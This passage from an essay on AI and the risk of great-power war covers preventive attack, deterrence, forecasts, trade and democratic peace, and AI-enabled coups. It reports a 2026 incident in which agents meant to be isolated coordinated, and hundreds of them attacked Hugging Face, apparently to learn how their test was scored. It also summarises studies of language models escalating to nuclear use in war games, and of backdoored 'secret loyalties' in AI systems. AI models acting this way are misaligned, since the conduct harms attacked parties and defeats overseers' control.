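Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also thought a state more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version published by RAND, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

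Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their analysis: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The worked example contains a version of each. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is the shift, 0.6 is the chance that an attack works, and 0.3 is its cost. The fourth corresponds to the assumption that the rival will take everything it can tomorrow. A state that expected its rival to share would have much less reason to attack.

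These variables suggest why the country in front might be the more dangerous one. A state without AGI would be attacking an already strong rival, with means that might only delay the rival's project. A state with AGI might believe that its new weapons made an attack safer and more likely to succeed. If it led by only six months, it would also be the declining state in the example, because its advantage would vanish when the rival caught up. Burdette and Demelash's conclusion therefore suggests that a nervous leader might attack, as well as the desperate laggard that much of the debate about AI and war concerns.

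According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger of a first strike is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Leaders who think AI will spread slowly through the economy and the army have time to catch up and little reason to bomb a rival. Clark concludes that experts who persuade politicians that AI is immensely powerful may help them prepare, but may also make an attack more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want leaders to understand the danger, so that the threat of sabotage can restrain them.

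Burdette and Demelash suggest making an attack less rewarding by spreading development over many well-protected data centres. This works better against missiles than against spies who copy or corrupt the model.

### The lead that leaders believe in

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes two steps that must occur before competition over AI leads to war. A leader must first have a motive for using force, such as fear or overconfidence, and must then decide that force is a good response. Mueller concentrates on the decision, whereas most writing about AI and war concentrates on the motive. The decision depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

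A state can have reason to attack even when it thinks its rival probably won't pull ahead. Suppose in the example that tomorrow's prize is 10, the cost of war is 0.3, and the state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 if the rival pulls ahead but otherwise stays at 0.6. Attacking today is the better choice once the state sees more than an 8 per cent chance that the rival will pull ahead, even if the rival's project is in fact making no progress.

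The harm from war matters just as much. If the harm to the state would exceed 5.6, attacking is the worse choice even if the state is certain to lose its position otherwise. Nuclear retaliation would do far more harm than that. So an open attack on a nuclear power makes sense only to a leader who also believes the war would stay limited or the enemy's weapons would fail.

Mueller also questions whether China would want to stop an American project. Chinese leaders might prefer to let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would have more reason to spy on the project than to sabotage it.

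He describes three ways to discourage an attack: defending the projects, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more attractive. Each has a weakness when the target is AI. Defence usually deters because attacks are expensive and may fail, but some attacks on AI cost almost nothing. If a cyberattack costs a government a thousandth of the loss it might prevent, it is worth trying whenever it has better than one chance in a thousand of working, unless the victim can penalise the attacker in some other way.

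A victim cannot retaliate if it cannot trace the attack. Even if it can, the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state might gladly sacrifice its own AI project to destroy a better one.

The third approach is to make peace more attractive to the rival. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future in peace, and Mueller thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel much the same. Shared research, access to technology or greater openness could help, though sharing technology may also give the rival better means of attack. A country also cannot protect its data centres to discourage an attack while leaving them vulnerable to reassure its rival.

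Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its army. This is sensible but hard to do, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous change, and Mueller points out that the US government has a relatively small voice compared with theirs.

He expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Small, cheap or secret attacks are harder to prevent, and one of them could escalate. If this is right, the most likely first strike against an AI project is a corrupted file or a disabled power line, and the danger of mass death comes from how the victim responds.

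### War that nobody planned

Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and says the historical evidence for this is strong. Leaders misjudge one another, but at some point they choose to fight. James Fearon, in his chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, also doubts that a leader would calmly plan a nuclear first strike. He worries more about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side fears that the other is about to fire.

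AI could affect such a crisis in opposite ways. Fearon notes that if both sides had broken into each other's military networks, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more reluctant to begin a complicated operation. If only one side had broken in, it might become bolder.

Officials might also ask AI systems for advice. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI short of superintelligence might miss things people grasp by intuition, and that an enemy might be able to manipulate it. In 2018 the strategist Kenneth Payne argued that an AI programmed to assume that its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

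In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues describe an early experiment on this question, in which language models ran eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, trade, arm or attack over a series of turns. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Companies have long since replaced those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

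In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They reasoned at length about what the opponent believed, and sometimes signalled one thing and did another, unlike the literal-minded machine he had imagined in 2018. But they were not more peaceful. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, although an all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly.

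These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions in a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about the chance of a real war. The models were playing a game in which nobody dies, and different rules or instructions might have produced more caution. Presidents can also ignore advice, as Kennedy did in 1962. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that people will keep control of launch decisions, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would honor these assurances. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon.

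### When an AI agent looks like an enemy

An AI system can cause a crisis without controlling weapons. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, shows how this could happen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

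From outside, a coordinated attack by hundreds of skilled hackers would look much like the work of a government. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, as it later reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Identifying the likely culprit took nine days from the start of the attack, compared with thirteen days for the whole Cuban missile crisis, even though OpenAI was willing to investigate and disclose what it found.

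The victim in this case was a company, and no government was on alert for war. The later breach of an Australian government health portal came closer to an attack on a state, but Australia is an American ally. Suppose instead that agents from an American company had broken into a Chinese military network during a blockade of Taiwan. Chinese officials would have had to decide within hours whether the intrusion was the first step of an attack. An American denial would not have helped much, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, made harder because the American government might not know the truth itself.

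The warning channel that the United States and China agreed on in September could shorten those nine days if companies detect their own runaway agents and report them quickly. It would also help if agents left clear records of who runs them. Mueller lists the ability to trace cyberattacks among the measures that can deter an attack without undermining efforts to reassure a rival.

### What forecasters expect

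Forecasts of great-power war vary widely, partly because forecasters answer different questions. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), about 40 per cent of some 350 strategists and other experts expected another world war within ten years. The share of experts who expect a war can differ from the average probability the whole group gives it. If those who expected a war each thought it 60 per cent likely and the others 10 per cent, the average would be 30 per cent.

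The Forecasting Research Institute (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked experts on nuclear risk and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, how likely it was that a nuclear conflict would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. Five per cent over about twenty-one years is roughly a quarter of one per cent a year.

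Both surveys can be right, since a world war could stay conventional or kill fewer people with nuclear weapons. Neither helps much with predicting wars over superintelligence, because forecasters have no past examples to learn from. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been, but the setting reflects how alarmed the experts who choose it are and is not a probability.

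Even the lowest of these figures, a 1 per cent chance of at least 10 million deaths, is an expected loss of at least 100,000 lives. AI would add to that risk if leaders came to believe both that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage and that they could stop it without a nuclear reply. Most of the evidence suggests that governments facing a nuclear power have not believed the second.

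## Do richer states fight less?

The hope that prosperity will make governments unwilling to fight is older than the atomic bomb. Norman Angell made the best-known case for it in *The Great Illusion* (1909), during the naval race between Britain and Germany. Each country assumed that a nation's wealth depended on its military power, so each feared that the other would seize its trade or colonies. Angell argued that neither could profit from doing so.

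### What Angell claimed, and what 1914 showed

Angell argued that wealth in a modern economy consists largely of loans, deposits and contracts, which have value only while people trust them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the panic would also ruin German firms that depended on London for credit. A sensible conqueror would therefore leave private property alone, and so gain very little. Angell wrote that no individual German got any Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace.

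He also pointed out that Belgium's 3 per cent bonds sold for 96 and Germany's for 82. Investors therefore earned about 3.1 per cent a year by lending to Belgium and 3.7 per cent by lending to Germany, so they apparently considered the weaker country the safer borrower. But Belgium was safe partly because the great powers had guaranteed its neutrality, and Germany invaded it in 1914.

Angell said that war was futile, even for a side that won completely, and that governments might start one anyway because they believed otherwise. "Not the facts, but men's belief about facts, shapes their conduct," he wrote. People often misremember him as saying that war had become impossible. *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (Angell, 1912) opens with a taunt from a speaker who had heard that the danger of war was an illusion. The speaker said that war had just broken out in the Balkans even though the "money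 power" had worked steadily to prevent it.

The First World War showed that trade and finance are not enough to keep the peace, since Britain had been Germany's largest export market. Britain and France won but ended the war deep in debt to the United States, so it did not show that conquest pays. Angell added in *The Fruits of Victory* (1921) that the winners demanded reparations in ways that made their own recovery harder, because their voters insisted on it.

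The First World War is also not a simple case of close trading partners going to war. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, point out that the 1914 crisis began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, in a part of Europe with weaker economic ties. Alliances then drew in the countries that traded most, which had settled several earlier crises without fighting.

The Second World War fit Angell's view of conquest less well. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman found that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial country. Nazi Germany took roughly a third of French output during the occupation, and most French firms kept working. A conqueror of automated factories might not even need willing workers, though the owners could disable the factories by erasing their software. If robots produced most of a country's wealth, much less of it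 would depend on the trust that Angell thought an invader would destroy.

### Evidence from many countries

Political scientists test whether prosperity makes fighting less likely by comparing many pairs of countries year by year. They count militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Gartzke studied pairs from 1950 to 1992 and found that countries had fewer disputes when they let money move freely across their borders. He measured this openness using International Monetary Fund (IMF) records of government restrictions.

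Greater wealth may make wars over borders less likely but distant wars easier to fight. Rich neighbours had fewer disputes than poor ones. Gartzke's explanation was that land had become less valuable relative to the cost of taking and holding it. But wealth also lets countries send forces far away, and among states without a shared border, richer ones were more likely to get into disputes.

In a 2005 chapter, *Economic Freedom and Peace*, Gartzke reported that the countries with the least economic freedom were about 14 times as prone to conflict as those with the most, but most of the conflicts he counted were far smaller than a world war.

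Other researchers have challenged Gartzke's method. Allan Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that Gartzke's claim that markets, rather than democracy, explain why democracies seldom fight each other depended on how he handled time and missing data. The IMF records also cover few communist countries during the Cold War, so the analysis leaves out many of the most hostile pairs of countries.

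Peace may also cause openness to trade, because firms avoid trading with a country that may soon be an enemy. In *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) allowed for effects in both directions and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, John Oneal and Bruce Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that trade did reduce conflict once they properly accounted for countries' sizes and the distances between them. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that between 1870 and 1938, countries with very close economic ties had more disputes with each other.

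The evidence on civil war is clearer. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin studied the years 1945 to 1999 and found that $1,000 less in income per head went with 41 per cent higher odds of a civil war starting in a given year. They think poverty is mostly a sign of a weak state that cannot police its countryside. This is good news for poor countries that become rich, but it has little bearing on the United States and China, which have strong states and fear each other.

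### Fear of losing trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. He argues that leaders care less about how much their country trades today than about whether it will be able to trade in ten years. A state that depends on imports and expects them to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight while it still can.

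Suppose, for example, that a state gains 10 if trade stays open and loses 20 if it is cut off, and that p is the chance it stays open. Peace is then worth 10p − 20(1 − p). If war is worth −5, the state prefers peace only when p is above 50 per cent. A state with a fifth as much at stake would gain 2 or lose 4, so it would prefer peace to war even if trade were certain to be cut off.

Japan in 1941 is the clearest case. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which stopped the supply that summer, and Japan attacked in December. Copeland examined 40 episodes in great-power politics between 1790 and 1991 and concluded that economic dependence mattered in about three-quarters of them, usually in the way his theory predicts. His conclusion depends heavily on how he interprets what leaders wrote in archival documents. States that fear a blockade also often fear invasion, which makes the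 effects of the two fears hard to separate.

If Copeland is right, restrictions on trade in AI chips carry a danger that doesn't show up in total trade figures. China could keep selling the United States hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods while expecting to lose access to the one import that might decide its future.

### Has war become rarer?

The world has become much richer since 1945, and no two great powers have fought a full-scale war since Korea. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker treats this as part of a long decline in violence and lists trade among several causes. By his figures, almost 300 of every 100,000 people died each year in armed conflict at the height of the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than one in the first decade of this century. The rate has since risen; the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted at least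 237,000 deaths from organised violence in 2022, about three per 100,000.

Bear Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the Dead*, objected to measuring war by deaths per head of world population, because that rate can fall just from population growth, even if governments are no less willing to fight. He measured how often states that were able to fight each other used force, and found no steady decline over two centuries. States used force more often during the Cold War and less often after it, and the wars that started were about as likely as before to become very deadly.

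Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) made a different objection in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*. A few enormous wars account for most deaths, so the average over any ordinary period is misleadingly low. They examined more than 500 conflicts over two thousand years and adjusted the death tolls for population. Wars with the equivalent of at least ten million deaths came more than a century apart on average. If such wars occur at random, once a century on average, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one is 44 per cent (e^−0.81 ≈ 0.44), so a peace this long could easily be luck.

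Aaron Clauset (2018) reached a similar conclusion from 95 interstate wars fought between 1823 and 2003. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish it from chance. Pinker replies that he never promised peace would last, and that his case also relies on changes in how people behave, such as the near disappearance of open wars of conquest between the major powers. This defence is reasonable, but those changes are a different kind of evidence from the war statistics, and people disagree about how durable they are.

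So the record is compatible with either a real decline in the risk of a great war or no decline. Nor can we tell from it whether wealth caused any decline. World income per head has risen more than fourfold since 1950, but nuclear weapons spread in the same years, which give the great powers a separate reason to avoid fighting.

### Things that growth cannot multiply

Even a very rich world would lack some of the things people want. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). According to Tyssedal's reconstruction in *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply can hardly be increased, if at all, without some loss of quality, which includes more than rank and power. His examples include Old Master paintings and beautiful landscapes, which nature or history limits, and status symbols, which lose their value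 when everyone has one.

Growth does not end competition for goods in fixed supply. If ten families want three houses on a lake and all their incomes rise tenfold, the same three families outbid the others at a higher price. Competition can also become wasteful. When more people seek the same few leading jobs, they all spend longer in education, but the number of jobs stays the same. Arms races work in much the same way, since two rival states can each spend ten times as much on their armies without changing which is stronger.

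In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity and considers what this implies for the risks of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite him as a contrast to the hope that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. Anton Korinek, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), agrees that scarcity will remain. Economists call a good scarce if its price is above zero. He expects land to become more valuable as machines make almost everything else more plentiful, and originals to keep their value because people like owning something rare. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, people would probably still compete with one another, for instance for tickets to the most fashionable events, even if AI surpassed them at art and sport.

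Scarcity alone doesn't lead to war, however. City housing is expensive in both Norway and Sweden, but they don't fight over it. Many positional goods would lose their value in a war, as a landscape does once an army has fought over it. A positional good matters for war if a state can take it by force and still enjoy it, as with a strait, a holy city or command of a region.

The supply is also not always as fixed as it seems. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), thinks Hirsch's definition is far too broad. Harvard has a limited number of places, but a country can build more universities. Tyssedal notes that when supply is only nearly fixed, one person's gain need not be exactly another's loss. Countries can likewise compete for standing in science, sport or exploration, so several can be first at something, though only one can be the strongest military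 power.

### When a rival's gain is a threat

Joseph Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* that states may refuse a profitable deal if it helps a rival more. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them.

Suppose a deal brings Drexler's thousandfold gain, with 100 going to country B and 900 to its rival. Without the deal, each has 0.5. If B ignores the gap, it accepts. But if B weighs the gap at k = 0.2, the deal is worth 100 − 0.2 × 800 = −60 to it, so it refuses, even though the deal would make it two hundred times richer. B refuses whenever k is above about 0.12. It would accept an equal split at any k, because there would be no gap. On Grieco's assumptions, a larger total makes a fair division more important, because the gap between unequal shares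 grows with the total.

The best reply is Robert Powell's argument in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a rival's extra wealth matters mainly because the rival might use it to attack. If the rival would lose more than it gained by attacking, a state should give little weight to the gap between them (k should be small). After 1945 the United States helped West Germany and Japan rebuild because it did not expect either to attack it, although both became strong industrial competitors. The argument is much weaker if new weapons make conquest easy, and the growth that creates the gap might also produce those weapons.

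### Fear and honour

In Thucydides, Athenian envoys explain their empire by fear, honour and interest. Abundance most directly affects interest, which may be the least important of the three. Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* (2010) classifies the motives of states that started 94 wars involving great or rising powers since 1648. Standing accounted for 58 per cent of the motives, security for 18 per cent, revenge for 10 per cent, and material interest for 7 per cent.

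These percentages depend on Lebow's judgement, because leaders have mixed motives and often hide them. A king who wanted a province for glory also wanted its taxes. But even if material interest were twice as common as Lebow found, it would make up about one motive in seven.

Someone who believes abundance reduces war can answer that people's ideas of honour change. Angell noted that duelling had once seemed natural for gentlemen and had then disappeared. Lebow also thinks that starting a war now tends to lower a country's standing. The wars of the 2020s show that some leaders still expect to gain from starting one, though they may be wrong.

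Fear is harder to outgrow, because a country can frighten others without meaning to. Angell gave an example in 1921, when many Americans wanted a navy stronger than any likely combination of rivals and called it purely defensive. A country with such a navy could judge its own disputes, such as the one over Panama Canal tolls, and Americans would never have accepted another country having that power over them. Greater wealth would not have made the demand for such a navy less alarming. The best answer to fear is still the stable defence that Drexler hopes for, or an agreement that the weaker side can verify.

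### If countries no longer needed one another

Arguments for peace through trade assume that countries will keep trading. Mark Gubrud doubted this in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. If molecular machines could make nearly anything from local materials, a country would have little reason to import goods or raw materials. Wage labour and world markets would fade away, and countries would lose a powerful common interest in a stable world order.

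Gubrud thought this would happen at a bad moment. Millions of people would have lost their work and might turn to demagogues. Countries that had lived by selling labour or minerals would depend on the advanced powers for technology, and those powers might demand loyalty in return, as old empires did. Governments would also be arguing over the newly opened oceans, Antarctica and space. Some would call for equal shares in a common heritage, while others would say that whoever arrived first could keep what they found, and might send armed forces to protect it. He thought this dispute was the most likely to divide even friendly democracies.

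Treaties already address part of this problem. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory, but governments disagree about whether a company may own what it mines there. Nobody has tested these rules while the resources were worth fighting for.

Self-sufficiency could also make war less likely. In Copeland's theory, a state fights partly because it fears losing supplies it cannot do without. A country that made its own fuel, food and machines would have nothing to fear from an embargo. Japan would have had less reason to attack in 1941 if it could have made oil at home. So the end of trade would remove both a restraint on war and one of its causes, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Gubrud allowed that "a harmonious, golden age of plenty would seem to be possible", but added that nobody knew how to organise one.

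The most dangerous period with AI may come before countries are self-sufficient. Until a country's robots can make all the equipment it needs at home, it will depend heavily on a few suppliers of chips and minerals, and it will have reason to fear that a rival will become self-sufficient first.

### Can past growth tell us about a thousandfold rise?

Nearly all the evidence about wealth and war comes from countries that grew slowly. World income per head has risen roughly fourteenfold since 1820, a period that included both world wars. A thousandfold rise is far outside the data, and formulas that fit ordinary incomes stop making sense there. If Fearon and Laitin's estimate held at every level, a country that went from $10,000 to $20,000 a head would cut its odds of civil war by a factor of about 31. At $10 million a head, the same formula would give odds too small to be meaningful.

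Drexler makes a similar point in favour of his own view in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he writes that past growth never offered leaders so large a gain within the time they plan for. So a thousandfold gain might sway them even though growth of 3 or 4 per cent a year didn't. He is right, but the lack of precedent also means that history gives his prediction little support.

Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have blamed wars on countries growing at different speeds. Faster growth can widen the gap between countries. If two equal economies grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year, the first is 10 per cent larger after ten years. If they grow at 30 and 20 per cent, the first is more than twice as large after ten years, and about eight times as large by the time it has grown a thousandfold. Both countries would be far richer by then, but the slower one would have gone from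 being an equal to being much weaker within a generation.

Some countries have gone to war during periods of rapid growth, and others have stayed mostly at peace. China's economy has grown more than thirtyfold since 1978, and China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, though its rivalry with the United States has sharpened. Japan's income per head roughly quadrupled between 1870 and 1940, and in those years it fought China, Russia and many other countries. Between 1950 and 1990, Japan fought no wars while its income per head rose almost tenfold. In this later period it had a new constitution, an American promise of protection and foreign markets open to its exports.

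## Which features of a country tip the balance?

Japan's new constitution changed who could take the country to war. Before 1945 the army and navy answered to the emperor instead of parliament, and in 1931 army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. From 1947 an elected parliament chose the government, and voters could remove leaders who seemed likely to start a war. Japan's case alone can't show how much this mattered, because so much else changed in the same years, so researchers have compared many countries.

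### Who bears the cost of war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will hesitate to approve one, while a monarch can start one without giving up his banquets. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli expressed this idea as the ratio of a leader's share of a war's gains to the leader's share of its costs. If a war would bring a country 10 and cost it 20, the country would lose overall, but a ruler who keeps 30 per cent of the gains and bears 5 per cent of the costs would receive 3 and lose 1.

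Elected governments seem to avoid fighting each other. Dean Babst checked 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments, according to Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a Stanford review. But democracies often fight other kinds of state. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali (1989) found them no less likely than other countries to start or join disputes.

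Kant's reasoning about the burdens of war should apply whoever the enemy is, so it cannot be the whole explanation. John Owen (1994) thought that citizens of liberal countries trust governments they regard as liberal and distrust the rest. James Fearon (1994) pointed out that voters can punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. Democratic leaders therefore have more reason to avoid bluffing, so a rival can take their threats seriously before a war starts.

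It is harder to establish whether democracy causes this peace. Kosuke Imai and James Lo, in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), calculated that a hidden cause could explain the pattern away only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs, Democracy Action Lab reports. For example, a cause found in 2 per cent of other pairs would have to be found in 94 per cent of democratic ones. By this measure, the link between democracy and peace is about five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

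In *Make Two Democracies and Call Me in the Morning*, Chiba and Gartzke (2021) found the opposite among neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2010: democracies were more likely than other states to attack a democracy. They object that peace may help democracy to develop, or that something else may produce both peace and democracy. To isolate the effect of democracy, they used low birth rates, which they took to make countries more democratic without influencing war in any other way.

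This result depends on the assumption that birth rates affect conflict only through democracy. Chiba and Gartzke defend the assumption with several tests, but a country with few children also has fewer young men to send to war, and parents may be less willing to risk an only son. Their study also counts militarised disputes, most of which never become wars.

*Triangulating War* (2018) gives another reason for doubt. It repeats the standard analysis 19,856 times, leaving out a different pair of countries each time. Of the ten pairs that contributed most to the pattern, only two were democratic throughout, and one was the United States and Canada, which have had few serious quarrels. Several others were pairs of dictatorships, such as Iran and Iraq. Democracies may therefore look peaceful partly because a few other pairs fought so much.

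Other explanations give democracy a smaller role. Christopher Layne (1994) studied crises in which democracies nearly fought, including the 1895 dispute between Britain and the United States over Venezuela's border. He found that leaders weighed power and interests, and he saw little sign that the public thought it wrong to fight another democracy. Some researchers think settled borders come before democracy, because a country whose territory is not under threat can safely limit its government. Honegger, in *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory*, replies that democracies are still more peaceful towards each other after allowing for settled borders, if the measure of democracy includes an active civil society. Trade and open markets are another possible explanation.

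This is little reassurance about the United States and China, since only one of them is a democracy. Differences among autocracies matter more for that pair. Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), classified autocracies by whether insiders could remove the leader and whether those insiders were civilians or military officers. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
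|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | About as likely as a democracy to start a conflict (Soviet Union after Stalin) | More likely (Argentina, which seized the Falklands in 1982) |
| Nobody can safely remove the leader | More likely (Soviet Union under Stalin) | More likely (Uganda under Idi Amin) |

Weeks argues that civilian officials who can dismiss a leader have much to lose from a failed war, while military officers tend to have more faith in force. Where one person dominates, nobody can reliably stop a reckless decision. The struggle to reach the top in such a regime also favours people willing to use violence. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* gives some support. In a list of 38 conflicts between 1946 and 2007, personalist dictatorships generally ranked ahead of military governments as initiators, but a simple count is weak evidence because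 it does not show how many countries of each kind existed.

Cause and effect are uncertain here too, since dangerous neighbours may lead a country both to strongman rule and to war. Collective leadership also did not stop the Soviet Union from invading Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Still, the finding is a reason to watch who can overrule China's top leader. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and many observers think Xi Jinping faces weaker checks than his recent predecessors did.

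Kant's restraint could also weaken in democracies. If robots do the fighting, a war may cost voters little more than money, so they have less reason to object. American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen went on for years without much opposition at home. A nuclear war would still kill voters, so this danger is greatest in wars that leaders expect, perhaps wrongly, to be fought only by machines.

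### How many people have to agree

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If an order has to pass through ten people, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

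Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later buys, and those systems might pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a few people at a company or ministry might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power or break into military networks. They recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the best systems for more than one group.

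A successful coup of this kind would produce a government much like the personalist regimes that Weeks found more warlike. Foreign governments would have less reason to trust its promises, because nobody at home could hold the ruler to them. The coup would also remove people who might hesitate in a crisis. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it, though accounts differ.

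But people in the chain of command do not always favour peace. Officers made conflict more likely in the military regimes Weeks studied, and Kennedy's military advisers wanted to attack Cuba. A ruler who feels secure at home may also have less need of a foreign war to win support. It is also unclear whether a usurper could trust the machines. Nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face, and a private robot army with similar faults would endanger its owner. Well-designed systems might refuse illegal orders more consistently than frightened conscripts.

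In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that people face violence from other states if nothing restrains those states, and from their own government if nothing restrains it. Each danger increases the other, because a country that fears invasion gives its leaders an army, secrecy and emergency powers, and leaders with those powers then alarm neighbouring countries.

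Deudney therefore wants institutions that restrain governments in both directions without putting a single ruler over everyone. Nuclear weapons show why written limits may fail. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but missiles can arrive within half an hour, so the president alone decides whether to launch. If AI shortened the available time further, more decisions would be made before parliaments and courts could intervene.

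His main historical model is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, the federal army was small, and the constitution divided power within the federal government and between it and the states. For more than 70 years, this arrangement kept the states from becoming armed rivals like those of Europe.

The case also weakens the argument, because the union broke down in a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. It had already conquered a large part of Mexico and the lands of many Native American nations, so limits on power at home did little to protect people outside the system. Deudney's claim is more convincing about what makes agreements last. A treaty between two rulers with no checks on their power may last only until one of them changes his mind or dies.

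### Who gets the gains

Average income can rise a lot while most people gain little. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises wages only under certain conditions. What an employer will pay depends on how much an additional worker would add to output. A factory whose machines need one attendant may produce a huge amount per worker, but a second attendant would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one.

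Britain's Industrial Revolution is Acemoglu and Johnson's best-known case. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by about 90 per cent and wages by about 123 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the faster wage growth after 1840 to trade unions, the spread of the vote and new kinds of work, such as building and running railways.

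The timing fits the first part of their explanation better than the second. Wages began to catch up in the 1840s, but most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Allen put more weight on investment, which took decades to catch up with the new machinery. Neither account gives much reason to expect workers to gain if AI and robots can do every new job as soon as it appears.

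Governments might stop looking after people whose work they no longer need. According to 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because nations needed educated citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and advanced AI may reverse this. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has little need for healthy, educated taxpayers, and one who lives on the output of machines would have even less. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write that automated policing and surveillance could keep such a ruler in power without public support.

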